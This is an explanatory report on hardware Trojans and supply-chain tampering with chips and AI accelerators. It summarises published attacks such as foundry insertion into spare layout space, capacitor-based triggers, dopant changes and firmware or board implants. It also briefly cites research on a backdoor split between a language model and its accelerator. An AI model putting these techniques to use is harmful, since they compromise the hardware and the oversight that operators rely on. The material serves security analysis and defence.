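# Tampering with chips during manufacturing and distribution

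## How a chip is designed, made and delivered, and who could alter it

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a thin piece of silicon carrying transistors and the wiring that connects them. Most companies that design chips no longer manufacture them. These *fabless* companies pay a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, to make them. Other firms then test the chips, package them, mount them on circuit boards and ship them. A dishonest employee at any of these companies could alter the design or the chip before the chip's owner first switches it on. A *hardware Trojan* is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry, made against the wishes of its designer or buyer.

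Chip design firms outsource manufacturing because a modern plant takes capital and process knowledge that a single design firm could not sensibly duplicate, as Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). AI accelerators, the chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, are made the same way. NVIDIA, which designs data-centre GPUs, states in its annual report for fiscal year 2026 that it uses outside suppliers for all phases of manufacturing. TSMC and Samsung make its wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products.

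Opportunities to tamper with chips are much better documented than actual tampering. Researchers have built chips with working Trojans, but Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues knew of no confirmed case outside research when they wrote *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency. They also doubted that a company would announce finding an infected chip.

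### From specification to installation

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast and on how much power. Designers turn this into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, commonly at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock. Some of the code comes in finished blocks licensed from outside vendors. Because the design is still readable text at this point, an insider can add a hidden function in a few lines, and a licensed block can already contain one. In *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, a white paper published by the chipmaker Intel, Areno (2020) adds that a doctored design tool could build extra circuitry into its output or send the design files to an outside server.

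Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of standard cells and the connections between them. A *standard cell* is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one logic function, such as NAND or XOR. The cells come from a process design kit, and each production process a manufacturer offers has its own kit, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *New study on the synthesis of cryptographic hardware implementations*. Foundries supply these kits and cell libraries, so they can influence a design before they receive it for manufacture. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) examines this opportunity for tampering, using a Trojan whose payload is inside an existing standard cell.

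Next, other software places every cell on the chip and routes the wires. The result is the *layout file*, which describes the geometry of every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII format. Some fabless companies do this work themselves. Others hire an external design house, which receives the whole design as RTL or as a netlist, when people can still easily read and edit it. Design houses commonly also add the test circuitry, which is extra wiring and registers that let a tester read the chip's internal state. Someone has to lock or destroy that access after testing, because it would expose sensitive data once the chip is on sale.

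The designer then sends the layout file to the foundry. The design could be altered at this step even if the foundry is honest. Dorschel and colleagues consider someone who intercepts the transfer, an intruder in the foundry's file storage or submission portal, and a single employee with access to intermediate files. Any of them could replace one standard cell with another from the same library, and the ordinary production line would manufacture the substitute.

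The foundry, or a mask house working for it, turns the layout into *masks*, which are patterned plates. The foundry uses these to print the layers of the chip onto a silicon wafer. Between printings it etches the wafer, deposits metal and implants the impurities, or dopants, that determine how each transistor behaves. The foundry has more freedom to physically alter the chip than any other party. A malicious foundry can edit the layout, alter a mask, or change the doping of existing transistors without changing the drawn shapes.

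Testers then apply input patterns to each chip and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They cannot add circuitry, but everyone who handles the chip later relies on their results. Areno warns that an attacker could falsify those results to hide a change made earlier.

A packaging firm then encloses the silicon and connects it to external pins. In an AI accelerator, this step also joins the processor to its memory; NVIDIA uses a packaging technology called CoWoS, which places the two side by side. The packager receives finished silicon and cannot redraw its circuits, but it can add components. Sisejkovic and colleagues give the example of an antenna inside the package that would let a Trojan receive a radio signal.

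In the next step, which the industry calls provisioning, the chip receives its secrets and its *firmware*, the low-level software stored in the device. The secrets may include a key for *attestation*, in which the device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. According to Areno, whoever loads this material could insert weak or duplicated values, or leave an on-chip fuse set so that restricted functions stay open. An attacker could also alter the firmware if the chip does not check a signature before running it. Such changes leave the circuitry as designed but still damage the *root of trust*, the component that a system assumes is correct and that its other security checks depend on.

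Board assembly involves other companies and parts. The German research institute IHP, working for the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), hid additional chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's mainboard. The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope and even on X-ray images, although solder points and extra conductor tracks can reveal such chips, according to idw's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), a press release on the study.

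Finally the product ships. The most extensive tests are over by then, and anyone who can intercept the product can alter or replace it. The buyer has a last chance to inspect it at installation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for organisations to assess a sample of AI accelerators before acceptance, checking that memory isolation blocks access by the host computer, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip carrying a dormant Trojan could pass all of these checks, because they test the chip's intended functions and don't search for hidden ones.

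### What counts as a hardware Trojan

A typical Trojan has a *trigger*, the condition that activates it, and a *payload*, what it does once activated. Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, illustrate the simplest kind with two added gates. The first is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. The attacker connects its inputs to internal wires that are rarely all 1 at the same time. The second is an OR gate inserted into an important wire, with the AND gate's output as its extra input. While the AND gate outputs 0, the OR gate passes the original signal through and the chip behaves as designed. When the AND gate outputs 1, the OR gate forces the important wire to 1, whatever its correct value.

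Ordinary testing misses such a trigger because it is so rarely activated. Suppose the AND gate is connected to 64 wires, each independent of the rest and equally likely to carry 0 or 1. A random pattern then has a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of activating it, and a tester applying a billion random patterns a second would wait about 585 years on average. An attacker can make activation even rarer by choosing wires that hardly ever change.

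A combinational trigger fires when particular signals coincide at one moment. A sequential trigger fires after a series of events over many clock cycles and typically tracks them with a counter, as *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes. Some hardware Trojans have no trigger and are always active. A Trojan's payload can leak a cryptographic key, halt the chip or degrade its performance.

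A backdoor that a company chooses to put in its own chip design is not supply-chain tampering, even if customers would object to it just as strongly. The same circuit is a Trojan if an employee adds it without the company's knowledge. Companies can also build in controls openly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks that would stop unauthorised use of AI chips, and lists a hardware backdoor planted during design or manufacturing as one way to circumvent or misuse those blocks.

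Accidental flaws can do as much harm as Trojans. In a legal notice in Areno's paper, Intel acknowledges that its products may contain design defects, known as errata. Sisejkovic and colleagues distinguish Trojans from accidental flaws by intent, and treat an unintentional modification as equivalent to a random fault. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because an examiner who finds a stray connection may be unable to tell sabotage from a mistake.

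A counterfeit is a chip sold under a false identity. It is often a recycled or inferior part, but its circuitry may be unaltered. Stealing a design does not alter the chip either, but it can help an attacker plan a Trojan, because someone who understands the design can choose a better trigger and a more useful payload.

### Why an attacker would act before delivery

Someone who breaks into a running data centre usually works in software, where the owner can monitor the intruder, install a patch or wipe the machine. But the operating system, the encryption and the monitoring tools all depend on the chip's circuits working as designed. Nobody can patch a Trojan out of finished silicon, as Dorschel and colleagues stress, and it may remain effective for the device's whole working life. An owner who knows about it can sometimes stop software from using the affected function. Otherwise, the owner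 must identify the bad chips and replace them. Altered firmware is less permanent, because the owner can replace it, provided that the chip's mechanism for checking firmware is sound.

An edit to the layout or to a mask affects every chip the foundry makes from it, with no further effort. The owner also has no earlier, clean state of the machine to compare with, because the change was made before they first measured it.

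The attacker has to commit early, often without knowing where the chips will end up, and cannot revise the circuit afterwards. The event chosen to trigger the backdoor may never occur. This kind of attack therefore suits patient, well-funded attackers, and most buyers have other threats to deal with first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most security situations, but become one for a data centre that rival states must both trust, because the parties need confidence in every firm along the supply chain, from NVIDIA and TSMC to Micron and Intel.

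### Collusion, and who poses the greater threat

Tampering is easier when several parties cooperate. Sisejkovic and colleagues outline a possible plot in which an insider at the chip's owner reveals that a processor will go into an aircraft's control unit. An external design house then adds a circuit that blocks the processor's instructions when it receives a radio signal. The assembly firm fits the antenna, and an employee of the aircraft builder installs the chip in the target plane. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes an accelerator supplier that, alone or with a model provider, splits a backdoor between a language model and the chip that runs it, so that the model can look harmless on trusted hardware.

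In June 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025). It adds one life-cycle stage to Areno's seven, for a total of eight: concept, design, integration (combining the company's own blocks with those of third parties), manufacturing, testing, provisioning, deployment and use, and end of life. An analyst starts from what an adversary wants, identifies the matching threat, works out at which stages someone could carry it out, and then assesses how much worse it becomes when adversaries at different stages work together.

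In the worked example by Rekhi and colleagues, Trojans can be inserted during design, integration or manufacturing. The example concerns circuits inside the chip, which nobody can add once the chip is packaged. BSI also counts tampering with boards, so according to its summary of the IHP study, *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes*, Trojans are possible at almost all stages. Nobody can insert a circuit during testing, but Rekhi and colleagues still call that stage critical because a corrupted test lets infected chips into the market.

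They then rate the severity of the threat from 0 to 10. It is 10 if the designer, manufacturer and integrator all collude, 8 if only the designer and integrator do, and 6 if only the manufacturer and integrator do. Collusion between the designer and manufacturer ranks below collusion between the designer and integrator. More colluders can insert more Trojans, which raises the chance that at least one escapes detection.

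These numbers rank severity but do not measure how large the differences are. Removing the designer from the conspiracy lowers the score by four points and removing the manufacturer lowers it by two, but this does not mean the designer is twice as dangerous. Rekhi and colleagues say they deliberately made the scale relative so that analysts can build their own around whatever they care about, such as how long an attack takes or how likely it is to succeed. They based the order on argument rather than measurements of attacks. The severity ratings also do not measure how likely any of these parties is to turn malicious.

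There are two reasons to rank the designer first. The first is that a good Trojan responds only to a very rare input, and designers know the inside of the chip well enough to choose one. The second is that manufacturers have to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The second reason is weaker, because a manufacturer can swap one standard cell for another or change the doping without adding any hardware. Jain and colleagues also point out that a foundry that runs the production tests knows the test patterns, so it can design a Trojan that none of them will set off.

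The first half is better supported. A foundry receives shapes and must work out the circuit's function from them before it can aim a Trojan at a specific target. It can insert one blindly, but then it has little control over the effect. Sisejkovic and colleagues roughly estimate the effort of an insertion as *E* = κ/τ and its impact as *I* = τ·δ. The work of understanding the design is κ, which runs from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device. τ is 1 on trusted premises and 2 on untrusted ones, where an attacker can move more freely. δ is 2 for a party with direct access to the design and 1 for a party without it. For a foundry employee who edits the layout, κ is 3 and both τ and δ are 2, so the effort is 3/2 and the impact is 4.

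| Who makes the change | Example | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of the design's owner | Adds a Trojan to the RTL | 1 | 2 |
| Employee of an external design house | Adds a Trojan to the RTL | 0.5 | 4 |
| Employee of the foundry | Edits the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Employee of the foundry | Changes the doping of transistors | 2 | 4 |
| Employee of the assembly firm | Adds an antenna to the package | 2 | 2 |
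| Employee of the equipment maker | Swaps in an infected device | 2.5 | 2 |

The inputs are assigned values, so this table too is only a ranking. Like NIST's assessment, it rates tampering as easiest for a party working on the readable design. Unlike NIST's, it treats the design's owner as trusted. It gives the foundry and the external design house the same top score for impact. Sisejkovic and colleagues conclude that external design houses and foundries pose the greatest threats in the chain.

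Someone who buys an AI accelerator has usually decided to trust the company that designed it, and so has ruled out the most dangerous party on NIST's list. The foundry is still a possible attacker. An honest designer can send it a clean layout file and receive altered chips. Dorschel and colleagues base their threat model on this case, in which the design is benign and the adversary appears only at the hand-off or afterwards.

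When a Trojan is inserted also determines which checks could detect it. A Trojan added during design is already in the layout file, so the finished chip will match the file, and a defender has to search the design itself. A Trojan added during manufacturing makes the chip differ from the file. A buyer who trusts the designer can therefore compare the chip with the file, provided someone can examine several billion transistors accurately enough.

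## Changes made at the foundry

Every foundry alters a layout file before printing it. Light blurs as it passes through a mask, which rounds off corners and shortens thin lines, so the foundry's software distorts the drawn shapes in advance to make the printed ones match the design. This is called optical proximity correction. The foundry also adds unconnected pieces of metal, because polishing leaves a flat surface only where metal covers each region about equally. These legitimate edits make the masks differ from the submitted file all over the chip. Someone with the foundry's exact correction recipe could repeat its edits on the original file and look for any remaining differences from the masks, but foundries usually keep those recipes confidential.

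In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) assume the attacker is a foundry employee who normally prepares layout files for production, and who can therefore open a layout, edit it and pass it on as part of the job. The employee can also look up the shape and function of every standard cell in the foundry's own library.

### Who could make the change

The attacker could be a single insider with access to the files. Perez and Pagliarini assume the attacker knows chip design and has commercial design software, but cannot add pins to the chip or rearrange its clock signals. The attacker also has to finish before production begins, which may leave little time because foundries typically run at full capacity.

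An outsider who breaks into the foundry's systems could make the same edits if they also steal the cell library and put the altered file back before anyone makes the masks. But an intruder who controls only the files cannot change how the production line processes a wafer, or send particular wafers to particular customers.

A foundry whose management takes part, by choice or because a government forces it to, can have a team study the design for weeks, make a second set of masks, alter the recipe its machines use to implant dopants, and falsify its own test results. But it has to rely on more people to keep quiet.

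### Logic added in spare space

The software that arranges standard cells on a chip leaves gaps between them for wires, then fills the gaps with filler cells, which compute nothing. Perez and Pagliarini replaced some of these fillers with a Trojan. They used the engineering change order, a function of ordinary design software that lets a designer fix a small bug in a finished layout without redoing the rest. This function needs the chip's netlist and an estimate of its timing, and an attacker can work out both from the layout.

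One Trojan leaks an encryption key through the chip's power use. Its main part is a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose signal keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Each flip draws a little current, so a short loop, which flips faster, draws more than a long one. The Trojan uses two bits of the key at a time to choose among four loop lengths. Each length draws a different level of current, so someone measuring the supply current can read off the two bits. A 128-bit key takes 64 such steps. The oscillator runs only after an encryption has finished, when the surrounding circuit is quiet.

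To test this, Perez and Pagliarini had a chip made in a commercial 65 nm process. It contained a fast and a slow core for each of two ciphers, the widely used standard AES and the much smaller PRESENT. Each of the four cores had its own Trojan.

| Core | Area filled with cells, before and after | Trojan's power at its four levels (simulated, µW) | Core's idle power across 25 chips (measured, µW) |
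|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 100 MHz | 75% → 78.2% | 20, 23, 27, 32 | 131.6 ± 10.4 |
| AES, 1 GHz | 72% → 73.0% | 169, 198, 227, 249 | 743.8 ± 108.1 |
| PRESENT, 95 MHz | 70% → 82.1% | 13, 16, 19, 22 | 74.4 ± 6.8 |
| PRESENT, 950 MHz | 69% → 80.3% | 17, 20, 24, 30 | 80.8 ± 7.8 |

The cores did not grow, because the Trojans occupied only space that had held fillers. All 25 chips worked normally, and the attack succeeded on every one. In the fast AES core, there was too little free space nearby, so the software scattered the oscillator's cells. The current steps there were around 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200, but the four levels were still easy to tell apart on any single chip.

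The signal was easier to read on the bench, where the experimenters switched on one core at a time and advanced the clock in short bursts while they watched the ammeter. In a working AI accelerator, thousands of other circuits would be drawing current too, and the attacker would need some way to measure it, such as a probe on the circuit board. But a larger chip uses more power overall, so an attacker could use a stronger signal without it standing out.

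Ordinary differences between chips partly hide this Trojan. In simulation, it raised the slow AES core's idle power from 75.8 to 79 microwatts, while that core's measured idle power varied by about 10 microwatts from chip to chip. An engineer who knew when to look could still notice the regular fluctuation after each encryption. Perez and Pagliarini suggest that a rarer trigger would hide it better.

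The insertion took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing time. Extracting the netlist from the layout took 17 minutes, estimating the chip's speed and power took 48, and adding all four Trojans took 6. Rebuilding the layout from the extracted netlist would have taken more than six hours. Perez, Imran and colleagues (2021) had concluded in *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion*, an earlier version of the work, that a rogue element in a foundry has every means it needs to insert such Trojans.

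The 71 minutes do not include the time needed to find the wires that carry the key, because that depends on the attacker's skill. The analysis would also take longer on a bigger chip, although the insertion would not. An attacker rushing to tamper with an AI accelerator would probably have to accept rougher estimates, which would make the Trojan easier to notice or less likely to work.

### A trigger that stores charge

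A digital trigger that counts events takes up a fair amount of room. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built one from 91 cells for comparison, then replaced it with an analog circuit about the size of one flip-flop, the standard cell that stores one bit. Their circuit counts with a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

The attacker attaches the circuit to a wire that rarely changes value. Each time the wire toggles, a small capacitor that has charged up to the supply voltage shares its charge with a larger one. If the larger capacitor is at voltage *V*, a toggle raises it by

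Δ*V* = *C*<sub>small</sub> × (*V*<sub>supply</sub> − *V*) / (*C*<sub>small</sub> + *C*<sub>large</sub>).

If the larger capacitor has nine times the capacitance of the smaller, each toggle closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the larger capacitor's voltage and the supply voltage. Seven toggles bring it just past half the supply voltage. Charge also leaks away, so the voltage falls back towards zero if the wire toggles only occasionally. Many toggles in quick succession push the voltage past a threshold, which triggers the payload.

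Yang and colleagues put this trigger into the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had the chip made in a 65 nm process. They connected the trigger to a wire that signals division by zero, an event that normal programs hardly ever cause repeatedly. The payload changed the flip-flop that records whether the running program has ordinary or supervisor privileges, so a program with no special rights could gain full control of the processor by dividing by zero in a tight loop. A second version needed two wires to toggle alternately, which makes accidental activation even less likely.

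Both versions worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set either off. With the wire toggling 120 million times a second, the smaller trigger fired after 7.4 toggles on average. At 10.9 million toggles a second, it took 11.6 toggles, and on two of the chips it did not fire at all. Process variation changes how fast the charge leaks, so an attacker who makes the trigger very hard to set off by accident risks having it fail on some of the chips.

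The circuit left few traces. It occupied less than 0.08% of the chip's area and delayed the wire it was attached to by 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock period of 4,000 picoseconds. In simulation, it drew at most half a microwatt, while the processor used over 6,000 microwatts even on standby.

This attack requires someone to run a suitable program on the chip. A cloud customer could do that on a rented machine, but an outsider with no access would need an indirect route, such as code in a web page, which Yang and colleagues did not test. They designed the chip themselves, so they knew the name of every signal. They argue that a foundry employee could find the same wires by simulating the extracted netlist. They did locate the privilege flip-flop in a netlist without meaningful names, using test programs they wrote to make the flip-flop change value at known moments.

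Later researchers have extended the range of triggers. *DELTA* (2022) presents another analog design intended to be stealthier. *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations* (2019) describes a Trojan that starts leaking when someone runs the chip above its rated clock speed or lowers its supply voltage. Its designers had it made in 90 nm and 65 nm silicon. An evaluation laboratory that tests the chip only under its rated conditions is unlikely to trigger it.

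### Altered doping

A foundry can also change what existing transistors do without changing the wiring. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) explain this in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* using an inverter, a cell that outputs the opposite of its input. One of its two transistors connects the output to the supply voltage (a 1), and the other connects it to ground (a 0). Implanting the wrong kind of dopant in the first transistor permanently connects the output to the supply. Doing the same at one contact of the second cuts the path to ground. The inverter then outputs 1 whatever its input, though every visible shape in the cell matches the design.

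Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as encryption keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted data. The generator makes each 128-bit number by encrypting an unpredictable 128-bit value *c* with an unpredictable 128-bit key *K*. The Trojan fixes every bit of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*. This reduces the number of possible outputs from 2<sup>128</sup> to 2<sup>*n*</sup> for someone who knows the fixed bits. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. The output still looks random to everyone else, because encryption turns even very similar inputs into very different outputs. With *n* = 32, the output passed NIST's standard suite of randomness tests.

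The change is small. Fixing that many bits means altering 224 flip-flops, and in each of them only 4 of the 32 transistors.

Intel's design also tests itself whenever the chip powers up. It feeds a known sequence through the generator and compares a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. Since the sequence is known, the attacker can simulate the test and try different fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes about two billion attempts on average. Intel had left out the usual test wiring for security, so this self-test was also the main check for manufacturing defects.

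In a second example, Becker and colleagues altered the doping of a few transistors in an AES circuit that its designers had protected against power measurements. The circuit still computed correctly, but one gate drew extra current for a particular combination of secret bits. In simulated measurements, the predicted and actual power use for the correct key had a correlation of 0.997.

Both Trojans were simulated but not made in silicon, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the added-logic and analog attacks. The manufacturing step is realistic, though, because some companies already vary doping in commercial chips to stop competitors from copying them.

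Changing the doping gives an attacker less freedom than adding circuitry, because it can only disable or weaken existing transistors. This makes it hard to build a trigger that waits for a rare event. Yang and colleagues argue that functional tests are therefore more likely to expose such a Trojan. The random number generator is an exception, because nobody knows in advance what its correct output should be. Replacing a standard cell with a look-alike is another way to change a chip's logic without adding circuitry.

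### Parts made to fail early

Heat and voltage gradually make transistors switch more slowly, until some signal arrives too late for the clock and the chip makes errors. Wires age too, as the current pushes metal atoms along them and eventually opens a gap. Designers leave a margin for both kinds of aging, and a foundry could reduce that margin by changing the doping or making a wire thinner.

Becker and colleagues describe a proposal by Shiyanovskii and others to change the concentration of dopants so that a circuit ages faster. They consider its uses limited because the attacker can hardly predict when a given chip will fail, and usually gains nothing except the failure. This would be of little use to a spy, but it might be useful to someone who wanted to slow a rival's computing, particularly if worn arithmetic units in an AI accelerator produced wrong results for a while before they stopped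 working.

Making chips fail early requires no trigger and very little knowledge of the design. The failures also look like poor quality, so a foundry could plausibly apologise and replace the parts. The manufacturer's reliability checks make this sabotage harder, since testers commonly run sample chips hot and at raised voltage to expose weak ones. The sabotage would have to be finely judged for the chips to pass those checks and still fail within a few years. There is less public evidence for wear-out Trojans than for the other three kinds.

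### How much the attacker must understand

How much an attacker needs to know depends on the target. To weaken the random number generator, Becker and colleagues had to know exactly which flip-flops hold *c* and *K* and how the self-test works. They could plan their attack because Intel had published a good deal about the design.

Reverse engineering means working out a circuit's function from its physical form. Someone who starts with a finished chip has to strip it layer by layer, photograph each layer and reconstruct the netlist from the images. A foundry already has the layout file, so it can skip these steps. But it still has to interpret what engineers call a "sea of gates", a netlist with no names and no marked boundaries between functions.

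Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and divided the analysis of a netlist into four steps. The analyst groups the gates into blocks, identifies what each block does, works out the algorithm the blocks carry out together, and finally interprets its purpose. Most research deals with the first two steps. Software can help with many separate tasks, but no tool does the whole job, and experts still have to check intermediate results. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, so claims about any single method deserve some caution.

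Their criticism that almost all the methods assume an error-free netlist matters less for a foundry. That assumption is unrealistic for anyone working from photographs of a chip, but a foundry employee can extract a netlist with almost no errors from the layout file itself. Their other objections still apply, such as that many methods need manual tuning or have only been run on unusually tidy circuits.

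The layout also shows where each cell is, and designers' software tends to put related cells close together to keep the wires short. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) uses these positions to work out which flip-flops belong to the same register, a group that stores one multi-bit value such as part of a key. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the original design, its groupings averaged 0.95 across nine designs, compared with 0.86 for an earlier method that uses only the connections. The largest of those designs had about 22,000 flip-flops, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a data-centre GPU. Knowing that 128 flip-flops form a register also does not reveal what the register stores.

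An attacker targeting one particular part of the chip needs much less than a full reconstruction. Perez and Pagliarini note that AES is easy to recognise in a layout because its structure repeats, and that an attacker can use its location to find the registers holding the key. PRESENT would be harder to spot by eye. Perez's doctoral thesis, *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits* (2023), treats this visual search as a weakness of the original method and describes a version that searches with reverse-engineering software instead.

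In *A Pragmatic Methodology for Blind Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2022), Hepp, Perez and colleagues present software that receives only a chip's layout, searches it for security-critical wires and inserts a Trojan there. They tried 96 combinations of trigger, payload and target on three cryptographic circuits and a small RISC-V microcontroller. Even in densely packed layouts, they could hide sophisticated Trojans with little effect on power or speed. A layout's vulnerability also depended on the room for wires and the position of the targeted parts, so a designer cannot judge the risk from free space alone.

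This weakens the argument that foundries, because they do not understand what they are making, pose less of a threat than designers. The software could aim at a target without names or design documents. But the targets were fairly small circuits, and cryptographic circuits are among the easiest to recognise. In *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (2026), Xu, Franck and Pagliarini trace the field's move from manual inspection to graph theory and machine learning, and list problems that nobody has addressed. On an AI accelerator, an attacker could probably pick out the repeated arithmetic units quickly. Finding the few flip-flops that control access to memory would take more work, unless somebody at the design company helped.

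### One mask, every chip

An edit made before the foundry produces the masks appears in every chip made from them, at almost no extra manufacturing cost. Changing a mask afterwards means paying for a new one, and a complete set for an advanced process costs millions of dollars.

Small chips are a partial exception. A mask often holds several copies of a small design side by side, and an attacker could alter just one. With eight copies, one chip in eight would carry the Trojan. The largest AI accelerators nearly fill the area that a machine can print in one exposure, so their masks hold a single copy.

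An attacker sometimes prefers to alter only some of the chips in a run, because if every chip is altered, a buyer who dissects any one of them could find the change. If only one chip in eight is altered, a buyer who examines five at random has about an even chance of missing the change.

A foundry could target selected customers by keeping altered versions of some masks alongside the originals and using them for only some wafers. The number of altered masks depends on the Trojan: a change in doping requires new masks only for the steps that implant dopants, while added logic requires many more. When Perez and Pagliarini inserted their Trojan into the fast PRESENT core, the wiring changed on six metal layers, including one that the original core had not used. Adding cells also changes the layers that form the transistors. A foundry could instead modify finished chips one at a time with a focused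 ion beam, which engineers use to cut and reconnect wires when they debug prototypes. This work is slow and delicate, and suits a handful of chips at most.

The foundry would also have to know where those chips were going, but it usually sends its wafers to a packaging firm before anyone has decided which buyer gets which device. An attacker who wants to reach one particular data centre may do better to intercept a shipment later. Alternatively, the attacker could put the Trojan in every chip and make the trigger selective. With A2, thousands of processors could contain the hidden circuit, but only the machines on which the attacker ran the right program would misbehave.

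### The risk to the foundry

A common objection is that no foundry would tamper with its customers' chips. Its business depends on other companies trusting it with their designs, and a single proven case of sabotage could drive them all away. The scheme would also need the cooperation of many employees, any of whom might reveal it.

This is a good reason to doubt that a commercial foundry would sabotage its customers on its own initiative. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an insider would do so alone, since the insider does not bear the company's losses and may be working for somebody else. In that case of an insider acting alone, the company is also a victim. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a message sent to a cryptography mailing list after Becker and colleagues published their paper, Metzger (2013) wrote that he did not want to have to trust "every single individual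 in a long supply chain", and that the issue was not distrust of the engineers who work on the hardware.

It is less certain than the published attacks suggest that one person at a foundry could insert a Trojan. Perez and Pagliarini showed that one person has the tools and needs little computing time. But they put the Trojans into their own chip before sending it for manufacture, as did Yang and colleagues, so neither team tried to get an edit past a foundry's internal controls. A foundry might require two people to approve each change to a file, or compare the final mask data with the customer's original. Checking the finished mask against the data used to make it would not help, because the insider would already have altered that data. The risk from a lone insider depends heavily on how well foundries guard against their own staff, and information about this is mostly not public.

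An insider at the foundry usually also needs someone to help after the chip is delivered, either by measuring the current of the chip that leaks its key or by running the program that sets off the analog trigger. An intelligence agency could arrange for both the insider and this later help.

Tampering is more plausible when a state puts pressure on the foundry. A government can order a company to cooperate, choose the few employees who need to know and threaten them if they talk. It may also care more about access to a rival's computers than about the company's sales. Fear of exposure deters it only to the extent that it expects someone to find the change and trace it back, and a doping change or a part that wears out early could pass for a manufacturing fault. But a country with a leading foundry earns a great deal from that foundry's reputation, so its government would have good reason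 to save such an order for a target worth risking that income. Such targets could include the data centres where a rival trains its most capable AI systems.

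## Tampering between the factory and the data centre

Once the foundry has finished a wafer, nobody can redraw its circuits, but an attacker further along the supply chain can still swap the chip for another, attach something to it, or change the keys and firmware it starts up with. This takes much less skill than altering silicon. A phone repairer can replace a chip on a board, whereas changing the doping of a transistor requires a production line. However, these changes leave more evidence, because an added part has a size and a weight, and the owner can read the contents of a rewritten memory chip. The attacker also has to handle each machine separately.

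A foundry's alteration usually reaches every chip in a run, so the buyer has no *golden chip*, a chip known to be unaltered that can serve as a reference. If someone tampers with a delivery in transit, the buyer probably owns hundreds of untouched machines of the same model and can compare a suspect one with those. But the buyer still has to inspect one of the altered machines to find the tampering. If an attacker alters 10 servers in a delivery of 2,000 and the buyer dismantles 50 at random, the chance of missing all 10 is about 78%.

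### Testing and packaging

The firm that tests the chips also grades them, because some run faster or have more working parts than others. A dishonest tester can sell chips that should have been scrapped, or pass off slow ones as fast. The motive is money, but these frauds also put into circulation chips that the designer has no record of.

A saboteur has more options during packaging. A packaging firm could replace one of the memory stacks beside an AI accelerator's processor, or add another piece of silicon. The extra piece could be made with an old, cheap manufacturing process, so the attacker wouldn't need a foundry that could make the accelerator. They would still have to design the piece, connect it to useful wires and get the finished package through its final electrical test, which is harder than anything an attacker would do to a circuit board. An X-ray image could show the addition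 if the inspector knows what the package should look like inside.

### Keys and firmware

An employee who loads secret keys into chips could keep a copy of them. Copying the keys doesn't alter the chips, so examining a chip would not reveal the theft. Anyone who has the copy can later use a different machine to sign attestation statements that appear to come from that chip. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by having each chip generate its own private key, which never leaves the chip, and issuing a certificate for the matching public key.

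Firmware is easier to change than circuitry, and a server contains a lot of it. Network cards, storage drives and power supplies each have small processors with their own firmware. An attacker's most useful target is probably the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small computer on the main board that lets administrators restart, reinstall and monitor the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, has warned that an attacker could exploit vulnerabilities in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers to add a lasting backdoor, and then use it to control all the software on the server, including language models and their training data.

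That warning is about an attack over a network. Someone with physical access to the server may not need a software vulnerability, because they can write to the memory chip that stores the firmware. They still have to get past any signature check at start-up.

The owner can look for such a change by reading the memory chip directly and comparing its contents with the manufacturer's file. Checking the version number reported by the controller isn't enough, because altered firmware can report the expected version.

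### Board and server assembly

The firms that assemble boards and servers handle thousands of parts from many suppliers. They can add a part that is not in the design, or replace a genuine part with a lookalike. They may also install counterfeit parts unknowingly if a supplier sends them.

An implant on a board can work without touching the main processor. For example, it might sit on the wires between a controller and the chip that stores its firmware, and change a few bits as they pass. Greenberg reported in *Wired* in October 2019 that the security researcher Monta Elkins had soldered a chip costing about $2 to the board of a Cisco firewall, using about $200 of equipment in all. When the device started up, the chip impersonated an administrator and changed the firewall's settings to give an outsider access.

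Elkins made little effort to hide the chip, although he could have put it under a metal cover. BSI's experiments showed that a careful attacker can hide a chip much better, but an inspector with the original drawings can still look for the extra connections.

### Warehouses, brokers and shipping

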